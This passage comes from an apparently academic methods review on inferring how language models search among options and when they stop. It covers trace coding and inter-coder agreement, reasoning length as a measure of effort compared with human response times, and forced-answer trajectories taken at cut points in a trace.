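3. Mark what the unit does with those options. An *evaluation* works out an option's value or checks it against a standard. A *comparison* sets one option against another. A *provisional preference* puts one option ahead but leaves the choice open. The *textual commitment* is the first statement of a settled choice.
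4. Have a second coder mark the same trace independently from the same written definitions, and measure how well the two agree.

Coders should read the units in order and without knowing the final answer. A coder who already knows that the answer is B may mistake a passing remark in favour of B for a decision.

Suppose a model has to choose among the five options from earlier, A = 6, B = 11, C = 9, D = 14 and E = 7, where each value again takes some work to find. It writes the following six lines.

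| Line | Text | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need an option worth at least 10. | States a standard |
| 2 | A comes to 6, which is too low. | First mention and evaluation of A |
| 3 | B comes to 11, so B would do. | First mention and evaluation of B; provisional preference for B |
| 4 | C comes to 9. | First mention and evaluation of C |
| 5 | That is worse than B. | Comparison of C with B |
| 6 | I'll take B. | Textual commitment to B |

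The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did. Suppose two coders each mark 30 of 100 units as evaluations, with 24 units marked by both and 64 by neither. Then $p_o$ is 0.88, $p_e$ is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is about 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

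Coders can agree closely on units and still disagree about the search. A second coder might read "B would do" in line 3 as a textual commitment and code line 6 as a restatement. The two coders would still agree completely on which options the model evaluated and in what order. But the second coder would conclude that the model settled on B as soon as it found it, as a satisficer would, and checked C afterward, while the first would conclude that the model was still searching when it turned to C. Researchers should also report how often coders agree on the conclusions they draw from the codes, such as the order of evaluation and the stopping point.

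### What the example shows about stopping

Take the first coder's version and read it as search data. The model examined A, B and C in that order, left D and E unexamined, and chose B. No fixed reservation level produces this pattern:

- With a level of 6 or below, the model would have stopped at A.
- With a level above 6 and up to 11, it would have stopped at B and never evaluated C.
- With a level above 11, nothing it had seen was good enough, so it would have gone on to D.

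The trace thus does not match the last-examined prediction from the experiments on people, and the model also did not follow the standard of 10 it wrote in line 1. A coder who took that line at face value would have classed the model as a satisficer.

Several other rules also fit this trace. The model may have decided in advance to look at three options and take the best, as the online book buyers may have done. It may habitually check one more option after finding a good one. It may also have begun with a standard above 11 and lowered it when C turned out to be poor, as people do when they are still learning what is available, though the starting standard given in line 1 would then be wrong. More traces could distinguish some of these rules. If the researcher moves the option worth 11 to the top of the list, a model that always looks at three options should still evaluate three, while one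 that checks a single extra option should evaluate two.

This analysis assumes that the text records the search, and coding alone cannot rule out two other possibilities. The model may have worked out D without writing about it and got 4 instead of 14. It would then be the miscalculating maximizer, and the same six lines would be an incomplete record of a full search. Or it may have settled on B before it wrote line 4, in which case the lines about C would be performative.

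### Studies that code reasoning at scale

The study by Wurgaft and colleagues comes closest to this procedure, although its subjects were people. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. The researchers had 640 people think aloud during ten puzzles each, and kept 4,947 attempts after removing those with nothing relevant in the transcript and some others. A language model then turned each transcript into a search graph, in which every point is a set of numbers still available and every link is an operation the player tried. The graph also records the order of these operations.

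The graphs could show which possibilities people had failed to consider. People solved only 20 percent of the puzzles that required division, compared with 59 percent of the others. Among those who failed a puzzle that required division, 47 percent had never tried to divide, at least out loud. A record of final answers would have shown only the failures. However, the graphs have no place for a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here", which rules out many possibilities at once without trying any of them. Reasoning traces could contain similar remarks, such as "the later options look too cheap", which reject several options without evaluating each one.

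Studies of models' own traces have mostly coded the kind of step rather than the option it concerns. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used categories that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld had developed from videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. His seven categories, which he called episodes, are reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring. Li, Fan and colleagues added an eighth, "Answer", to mark where a model commits to a final solution. They collected responses from 15 models to 100 competition-level mathematics problems and had GPT-5 label each of the 410,991 sentences.

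Reasoning models used between 9 and 14 percent of their text for exploring, or trying out possible approaches, compared with less than 3 percent for ordinary models. The "Answer" label was rare until near the end of a trace, then rose sharply. This roughly fits the idea that models search first and commit late, but the label shows only when the commitment appears in the text.

The study also found that reasoning can continue after the first stated answer. Traces that moved from an answer back to verification were somewhat more likely to be correct, while traces that went straight from exploring to an answer were less likely to be correct. These are correlations from a model fitted to 500 traces, so they don't show that the extra checking caused the better results. The findings suggest that coders should continue past the first stated answer, since the model may still change it. The scheme's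 "Explore" label doesn't identify the approach under consideration, so recovering a search order would require an additional code for the option.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials in which agents built on 17 models chose between two products in an online shop. The researchers varied the products' prices and ratings and sometimes added a persuasive line, such as a claim that one was a best seller. The agents had to write down their thinking and keep notes before each action. GPT-4o then coded whether this text mentioned price, rating, the persuasive line or anything else, and which of these had decided the choice.

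The attributes that agents mentioned matched fairly well with those that influenced their choices in the experiments. But the choices also suggested that agents looked at ratings first and turned to price when ratings were equal, and Cherep and colleagues found this sequence hard to see in the written text. The judge also put many deciding factors under "Other", which they took as a sign that it may have misread some of the text. They consider the experiments more reliable than the agents' notes as evidence of what caused a choice. (Whether the reasons in a trace made any difference to the answer is a separate problem from coding them.)

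### Mentioning an option without examining it

Many traces begin by restating the question. If the model opens with "The options are A, B, C, D and E", it has mentioned every option, in the prompt's order, before evaluating any of them. A coder who treated each mention as an examination would record a complete search. To avoid this, the procedure above marks first mentions and evaluations separately, and counts a statement as an evaluation only if it says something about the option's value. This test is imperfect, since "E looks weak" might be the result of a calculation or a guess.

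An agent may also mention something because its instructions told it to. Cherep and colleagues told their agents to visit both product pages and record the information there, so a price in an agent's notes shows that the agent followed instructions but may show little about how it chose.

Their shop offers a safeguard, however, because agents could see a product's details only by opening its page. A log of opened pages therefore records what an agent looked at, as the boxes in Mouselab do for people. If the five options were on separate pages and the agent never opened D's, the missing mention of D would reflect a real gap in the search. If it had opened D's page, the coder would know that the written record might be incomplete. Agents in these trials generally opened both pages before choosing, and some went back to look again. But there were only two products and the agents were told to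 view both, so the log provides little evidence of when an agent would stop on its own.

The order in which a model evaluates options may also come from the prompt. A model that writes about A, then B, then C may be searching in that order, or it may only be following the list. The listed order can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), a simulated search that followed the order of names predicted three models' solutions about as well as chance. Coders can still give more weight to departures from the list, because copying does not explain why a model skips from A to D and then returns to B.

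### Errors by model coders

Hand-coding long traces is slow. Two of the researchers in the Game of 24 study took an average of more than eight hours to code 50 attempts. At that rate, coding every attempt would take over 800 hours, whereas a language model coded them all in under two hours for \$74. All seven models tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best came close.

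Results elsewhere vary widely with the task and the model. In the study of mathematical reasoning, GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.83 against human labels on 7,067 sentences. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested newer models on several kinds of text. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original annotations at 0.64 and 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, while a new group of human coders scored 0.46. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models that coded descriptions of group behaviour agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.57 for people.

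Clear definitions make coders agree much more often. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models respond when users push back, had the same six models code 198 transcripts under two sets of instructions. Kappa against the author's labels was between 0.68 and 0.81 with rules written in advance, and between 0.84 and 0.91 with a detailed codebook. Agreement also varies by label, so an average can hide a label with poor agreement. In *BiasTrace* (2026), which coded reasoning traces for signs of bias, a model judge agreed with people at 0.64 to 0.84 on some labels and at 0.30 to 0.46 on others. The researchers dropped two labels that fell below 0.3. When coding a search, first mentions of options should be easy to mark reliably, while the line between a provisional preference and a commitment is probably the hardest to draw.

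Small error rates add up when a conclusion depends on a sequence. GPT-5 matched the human label on about 86 percent of sentences. A coder with that accuracy on each line of the six-line trace, and with independent errors, would get every line right only about 40 percent of the time. Many errors would not affect the conclusion, but missing the evaluation of C would make the trace look like a clear case of satisficing. A coder that tends to overlook brief evaluations would make models seem to stop sooner than they do. Researchers can check for this by having people code a sample of the passages that follow each provisional preference, where such mistakes matter most.

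### Access to the raw trace

Coding requires the reasoning text as the model wrote it, which researchers often cannot get for closed models. Li, Fan and colleagues had full traces from seven open models, but only the final responses of o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Less than 1 percent of the text in those responses counted as exploring, so they looked much more like the output of ordinary models than like the open models' traces. A researcher who coded them as traces would have concluded that these three models hardly searched.

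Some providers have shown users a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. For studying search, a summary is more like a retrospective report than a think-aloud transcript, and it may leave out the details that matter. "The model compared several options and chose B" would be a fair summary of the six-line trace, but it omits that the model evaluated C after finding that B was good enough. A summary could also put the options in a more logical order or drop one that the model considered only briefly, and readers could not detect either change without the original.

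Cherep and colleagues asked closed models to write out their thinking, which gives researchers a text they can code in full. But some of their agents ran on models such as o3 and GPT-5, which also produce hidden reasoning before any visible text. The visible text could then describe a search the model had already finished, so the order in which it mentions options is weaker evidence than the order in a raw trace. Open models are therefore better suited to studies of search order and stopping, because researchers can generate and read their traces in full.

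## Length of the reasoning as a measure of search effort

Companies that hide a closed model's reasoning often still report its length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some researchers use this count as a measure of effort, much as psychologists use response time. They can do so without categorizing the content of the reasoning.

### From response times to token counts

People generally respond more slowly when they have more options or information to take in, so response time roughly indicates how much processing a task required, and sometimes what kind. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other items on a screen. They are probably checking the items one by one if each added item lengthens the response time, and taking in the whole display at once if added items make almost no difference. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026),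 Wick applies this method to models that process images, measuring reasoning tokens instead of seconds.

A single response time is noisy. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, points out that it combines perception, reading, attention, deliberation and hand movement. A token count leaves some of this out, because a model processes the prompt before it starts writing and doesn't have to press a button. It also does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so the count measures how much computation came between the question and the answer, but not how much of it helped the model choose.

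### The correlation with human response times

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (Andrea de Varda and colleagues, PNAS, 2025). For each problem, it compares people's average response time with the length of a trace by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The problems came from seven tasks: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning about everyday causes, and visual puzzles that require working out a rule for changing a grid.

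DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer traces on the problems that took people longer. Within a task, the correlation between trace length and people's solving time ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. It averaged 0.57, which means that either measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Between tasks the correlation was 0.97, so the tasks that were slowest for people also produced the longest traces. This is less impressive than it looks, because there were only seven tasks and they differ greatly in how much work they need. Five other open models gave similar results.

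### Objections and replies

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarise three published objections and the replies to them.

Vankov and colleagues doubted that models adjust their effort to the problem. They changed the reasoning effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that models may have learned templates for how much to write. De Varda and colleagues replied that token counts do rise with complexity, and that the trace for a trivial sum shows only the minimum a model writes.

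Hu and Wang tested this reply by making arithmetic problems harder in four ways, such as adding a third number or requiring a carry. The harder version produced more tokens on average in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were written in numerals but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same difference. A model following a crude template for arithmetic problems would not produce that pattern. Hu and Wang also cite an experiment on distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's traces. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but the lengths had an average correlation of 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated, which were trained by reinforcement learning. Copying long traces was evidently not enough to fully reproduce the match with human response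 times.

The best counterevidence comes from a task where the true amount of search is known. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes to write out the steps of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and then give a path. On new mazes of the same type, the model's traces were roughly as long as the algorithm's, but on some other types the two lengths were unrelated. In grids with no walls, the model found a valid path only 5% of the time and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much search it needs. Their model learned purely by imitation, so the result may not carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning. It does show that text in the format of a search can be much longer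 than the search the problem requires.

Dujmović raised the separate problem that two systems can behave similarly without working in the same way. For instance, a satisficer and a maximizer could both take longest on the problems where each option is hardest to evaluate. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were comparing how people and models allocate effort, not the steps they take to reach an answer, and agreed that the question needs more evidence.

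Hu questioned whether traces are faithful, since the text of a trace may help the model produce the text that follows without representing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to track difficulty. People also take longer over harder problems, even though their spoken thoughts don't fully reveal their thinking.

This reply successfully defends the correlation between length and difficulty, but it doesn't show that length measures search, which is what a study of search most needs. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens when one of five options is clearly the best and 200 when two are close. The length of its traces would track difficulty even if the extra 150 tokens discussed options that had no bearing on the choice. A researcher who treats length as a measure of how many options the model examined has to assume that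 the extra text went into examining them, which is an assumption about faithfulness.

### Changing the reasoning budget

Hu and Wang also tested whether the match with human response times depends on how much reasoning a model is allowed. They ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the visual puzzles. The correlation between tasks was 0.89 at all three settings, and the average correlation within tasks stayed at about 0.5.

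However, the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang had noted that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not change trace length. Their statistical test was also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it made some, which is below the usual threshold of 3 for moderate evidence. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting acts as a ceiling on length, while training determines how the model divides its tokens among problems.

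An effort setting with a large effect could also leave the correlation with response times unchanged. If high effort doubled the length of every trace, the same problems would still have the longest traces, so the correlation would not change. The same would be true if a model stopped halfway through every search. The correlation therefore reflects how a model divides its effort among problems and carries almost no information about how far it searches before stopping.

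### Difficulty set in advance

In most of these studies, the researchers inferred difficulty from people's response times or errors, but Davidson controlled it directly. 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts varied in topic, author, replies, number of likes and which slur they contained, if any. When one post's slur was far more offensive than the other's, that difference could be enough to decide between them, but when both contained the same slur, the person or model had to consider something else.

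People took 31 percent longer when the slurs were the same, and the models' traces were 51 to 306 percent longer. All the pairs were about equally long and none had a correct answer to memorise, so this is some of the clearest evidence that difficulty itself lengthens traces. Davidson acknowledges that the models may still have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons.

The correlation between trace length and response time was much weaker for single decisions, at only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, but averaging over random groups left it about the same as for single decisions. Length is thus a good guide to which kinds of choice are hard but a poor guide to what happened in any one choice, since it accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in how long individual people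 took.

Davidson explains the result with a form of satisficing in which the chooser checks the most important feature first and looks at others only if that feature doesn't settle the choice. A sample of 200 reasoning summaries from Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this account. The summaries mentioned the posts' topic in 95 percent of cases when the slurs were the same and 78 percent when they differed. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were the same. But this evidence comes from coding the summaries' content, and trace length alone could not have provided it, because a longer trace could equally have come from a model that went over the same slur several times.

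### Abductive reasoning and invented words

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for something. Nothing in the logical form of the problems marks them as hard. The 120 participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose one of two accounts of what happened in the middle.

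Participants took longer to respond to items with more words (a correlation of 0.67), mostly because there was more to read. If models also write more about longer items, token counts and response times will be correlated even if neither reflects the difficulty of choosing. Arthur therefore removed the part of each measure that item length predicts. Across 160 items, the remaining correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models, and all were statistically significant.

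DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning but wrote out its steps on request, had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33, but the difference was not significant, so this experiment doesn't show that reasoning training creates the correspondence. Arthur also ran some models repeatedly with randomness in their output and averaged the lengths. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging over 25 runs raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so the length of one trace, like one person's response time, seems to be a noisy measurement.

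The correspondence largely disappeared in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), by Chen, Loca and colleagues. A pseudoword is a word-like string of letters with no meaning. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords seemed closer to it in meaning. In another, 60 more people matched a pseudoword to one of two real words. Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini the same 50 items from each experiment, with two versions of the instructions.

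| Model and instructions | Target is a real word | Target is a pseudoword |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, plain | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to answer as a young Italian speaker | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| o4-mini, plain | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| o4-mini, told to answer as a young Italian speaker | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Only the correlation of 0.28 was statistically significant, and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. But with 50 items, a correlation has to be about 0.28 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed relationships as weak as some of those Arthur found. The two reasoning models also agreed with people's choices no more often than chance when the target was a real word. People may have been relying on associations between sounds and meanings that the models lacked. If so, there was little reason to expect people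 and models to find the same items hard.

### What length can show about stopping

People and models can find the same problems hard and still stop under different conditions. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people who succeeded had spent about 27 percent longer than people who failed, whereas models produced longer traces when they failed. Some people apparently gave up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of similar length.

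The intuitive problems showed the same pattern, but the relational ones fit it less clearly. When Wang analysed people and models separately on the relational problems, successful attempts were longer for both, though each model had made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by one model. Even so, the visual puzzles show that a correlation across problems can hide a difference in when people and models stop.

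An experimenter can get somewhat more out of length by choosing the menus, as in visual search. Suppose the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and a satisficer has a reservation level of 10. Each option then has a probability $p = 1/2$ of being good enough. From a menu of $n$ options, the satisficer examines on average

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

options, which is 1.94 for a menu of 5 and almost exactly 2 for a menu of 20. A maximizer examines 5 and 20. If evaluations take up most of the trace, a maximizer's traces should become about four times as long and a satisficer's should hardly change.

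Traces that stay the same length would be evidence against a full written search, but they would not establish a reservation level. An agent that always examines two options would also produce them, and so would a model that reads the whole list in the prompt but writes only about its favourites. To distinguish a satisficer from an agent with a fixed quota, the experimenter could make good options rarer. If only one option in four reaches 10, the satisficer examines about four options from a menu of 20, while the agent with a fixed quota still examines two. Caplin and colleagues used similar grounds to reject the explanation that their human subjects searched for a fixed time. With models, however, longer traces for the poorer menus could also mean that the remaining options were harder to tell apart, since Davidson's experiment suggests that this difficulty lengthens traces too.

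Length is an even more ambiguous measure of search effort for a single trace. Suppose evaluating one of five options, A to E, takes about 30 tokens, and a model writes 90 tokens and picks B. It may have evaluated A, B and C, or evaluated A and B and then checked B again. In a puzzle, the extra text might record a dead end. Some of the 90 tokens may also be performative.

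## Interrupting the reasoning to record provisional answers

Researchers who can run a model themselves can find out which option it favoured partway through a trace by cutting the trace at successive points and forcing an answer at each. These answers make up the model's answer trajectory, which can't be inferred from the length of the trace.

### How to take a forced answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used forced answers to test whether a model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 traces for each question, with an average length of only four sentences. They cut each trace after every sentence, asked for the most likely answer, and counted how often it matched the answer after the complete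 trace. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

How much the answers depended on the trace had little to do with whether reasoning improved accuracy. Answers to logic questions from China's civil service exam depended on the trace more than answers in any other set except algebra, yet reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions by just one percentage point.

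Reasoning models now write hundreds or thousands of tokens, so researchers can take many more forced answers from each trace. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, describe a procedure typical of current work:

1. Let the model finish its trace, then split the trace into sentences.
2. Keep the question and the first $i$ sentences, and delete the rest.
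3. Add the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer, so that the model has to name its choice next.
4. Record the answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is the option to which the model gives the highest probability.
5. Repeat for every $i$ from 0, where the model has written nothing, to $n$, where the trace is complete.

The details vary because a model may respond to the interruption by working on the problem further instead of giving its current answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) describes a version that forces five answers every 30 tokens and keeps them short to leave less room for a fresh solution. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, discards any response in which the model resumes its calculation instead of answering.

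### Describing an answer trajectory

Let $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the forced answers. Datta and colleagues define the last switch as

$$t^* = \max\{\,i : a_i \neq a_{i+1}\,\}$$

and set $t^* = -1$ if the answer never changes. The commitment point is the next cut, $t^* + 1$. The number of switches is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} [\,a_i \neq a_{i+1}\,]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

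Some switches last only a moment. A brief flip starts at cut $i$ if the model leaves $a_i$ and returns to it after at most $k$ other forced answers. In symbols, there is some $\ell$ between 1 and $k$ for which

$$a_{i+\ell+1} = a_i \quad\text{and}\quad a_{i+j} \neq a_i \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, \ell$$

Datta and colleagues use $k = 3$. To remove such flips they apply hold-for-$k$ smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared at $k$ cuts in a row:

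$$\tilde a_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i = a_{i-1} = \dots = a_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde a_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trajectory A, A, D, A, A, B, B, B, B, with cuts numbered from 0, switches three times, first to D, then back to A, and finally to B. The last switch is at $t^* = 4$, so the model commits at cut 5. If the smoothed record starts at A, hold-for-3 smoothing gives seven As followed by two Bs. This removes the brief flip to D but makes the switch to B appear two cuts late.

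Smoothing can distort the trajectory more when a model spends only a sentence or two on each option. Hold-for-3 smoothing turns the trajectory A, B, B into A, A, A, which loses the model's actual choice, B. A study of search therefore needs several cuts for each option, or a smaller $k$. It should also report the unsmoothed trajectory, because a brief flip may be a real provisional choice.

### When the answer stops changing

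Datta and colleagues took trajectories from several models on four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with numerical answers, writing a search query, and choosing a software tool. They report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer in only 32 percent of cases and wrote 760 more tokens after its last switch, averaged over the tasks. The results differed widely between tasks. In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from the raw trajectories and the second from the smoothed ones.

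| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changes | Switches per trace | Tokens after last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer to about four in five of the mathematics problems, so the overall figure of 32 percent depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The figure of 760 tokens is close to the plain average of the four smoothed values, while the raw values average only about 550. The token counts also seem to leave out traces in which the answer never changed. If so, the smoothed figure for tools is based on about a dozen traces out of 1,000.

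The general finding holds despite these complications. On three much harder benchmarks, including a set of competition mathematics problems from 2026, the models still wrote between 32 and 67 percent of their reasoning after the last switch.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a task that looks more like choosing from a menu. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. In each of 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart, and recorded the probability of each move.

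The median commitment point came 49 percent of the way through the trace. Before committing, the model switched its preferred move six times on average. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. Okcu and colleagues found nearly the same rise when they used only the cuts before the trace first mentioned any move as a candidate, so the rise was not simply due to the model repeating a move it had already written down.

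The text settled much later than the forced answers did. Okcu and colleagues date textual commitment from the first concluding sentence that names the eventual move and after which no sentence names a different one. They found such a sentence in 753 decisions, and the forced answer had stabilised earlier in all but one of them. The median lead was 523 tokens. The definition may account for part of the lead, since a model that settles on "right" and then explains what is wrong with "left" counts as committing late in the text. The lead is also known only in hindsight, because even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9 percent chance that it would still switch at least once more.

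*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper change. Reasoning models from several families often switched from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened traces by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of performance. The tasks may explain the difference from the grid, since a single calculation can settle a problem, while reading a map supplies evidence gradually. In both cases, the model keeps writing after its forced answer has stopped changing.

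A model's preferred answer can change late in its reasoning. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Listeners usually infer this, although the sentence is also literally true if all the boys play. When forced to answer without reasoning, Qwen3-8B favoured the everyday reading 35.8 percent of the time. This rose to 52.0 percent after 128 tokens of reasoning, then fell to 1.1 percent by the end of the trace.

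In 67.4 percent of the traces, the model gave the everyday reading at some early cut and the literal one at the end. This share is somewhat generous, because a trace needed only one everyday answer across up to eight cuts to count. A model that took the first acceptable reading would have kept the everyday one, so these traces do not look like satisficing. A researcher who stopped the model after 128 tokens would often have recorded the opposite of its final choice. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the later fall in everyday answers but no early rise.

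### Interrupting people and interrupting models

The people in Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment knew in advance about the random interruption, which gave them a reason to search less. When researchers cut a model's trace afterwards, the model has already written the whole trace under ordinary conditions, so the cut cannot have changed how far it searched. Researchers can also return to the same point repeatedly.

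The disadvantage is that the model may not have chosen an answer before it was forced to give one. In the experiment with sums, the computer recorded an option that the person had already selected, whereas a model chooses when told to answer, as the customer in the stereo shop might. Boppana and colleagues point out that the model runs through its network a few more times before it names an answer, and can combine information from all the earlier text as it does so. With the five options, it could compare B and D for the first time at that moment, because both are in the prompt. The forced answer therefore shows what the model can choose at that point, which it may not have worked out before the cut.

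People also started each round with an option worth \$0, so their first click meant they had found something they preferred to nothing. A model that has to answer before writing anything must name one of the real options, even if it has evaluated none of them. In the grid experiment, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34 before any reasoning, compared with 0.25 if all four moves were equally likely. Most of this early preference came from a bias towards moving right. The average was 0.66 for decisions that ended in a move right, but 0.14 for those that ended in a move up or down. Adding a worthless default option to the menu would let the model show that it has not yet found anything, though it might never choose that option.

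### When unfinished text distorts the answer

Cutting the reasoning short can also make a model look less capable than it is. Dalton gave 100 four-digit additions to two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, taken from different stages of its training. With no reasoning, the versions solved 99 and 98. When Dalton supplied two thirds of a written solution and demanded an answer, they solved only 17 to 22, depending on which version had written the solution and which was answering. With the complete solution, they solved 89 to 96.

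The model could still add, but a half-finished solution is full of partial results, such as the sum of one column, and these probably make it more likely to give an intermediate number when forced to answer. Dalton therefore distinguishes being able to answer correctly at a cut from being committed, which requires a correct answer at that cut and every later one. By this measure, at most 19 percent of the trajectories in any group were committed halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44 percent after four fifths.

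These additions are a counterexample to the idea that models generally decide early. They also show how much the conclusion depends on when the answer is forced. The answer forced before any text, taken alone, would suggest that the model had no need to reason, while the later cuts alone would suggest that it worked out the sum near the end. In a choice among options, a sentence such as "C comes to 9" could similarly produce a forced answer of C merely because the text has just mentioned C.

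Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid demanding an answer. At each token they calculate the probability that the model would continue with each of a few complete answer phrases. For a yes-or-no question they take the difference

$$\delta = \log P(\text{“yes” phrase}) - \log P(\text{“no” phrase})$$

A value of 2 means that "yes" gets 88 percent of the probability given to the two phrases. Another small Qwen model answered questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had to write a few lines of working before its verdict. On average, its preference passed this threshold 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, and stayed on the eventual answer from then on. For five options, researchers would score five phrases. The method does not need an instruction to stop, but the result still depends on how the phrases are worded, and the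 method scores verdicts mid-sentence, where the model was not about to write one.

### Letting the model go on reasoning

Researchers can also cut the trace and let the model continue reasoning freely from there, which is called resampling. This needs some randomness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that always writes its most probable next token will reproduce the rest of the original trace. It will then give the same answer from every cut, regardless of when it committed to that answer.

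Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared resampling with forced answers on 20 traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The traces came from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. At each sentence they collected 100 forced answers and 100 free continuations. To measure how much a sentence $S$ mattered, they compared the final answers that followed it with those that followed a replacement $T$ with a different meaning:

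$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\bigr]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ and equals 0 if they are identical.

Forced answers changed most after calculations, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits are needed to write a base-16 number. It first pursued the answer 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In the thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal. When the model continued freely from that sentence, it reached the correct answer, 19, much more often than from earlier sentences. Forced answers did not show this change because the model had not yet done the conversion.

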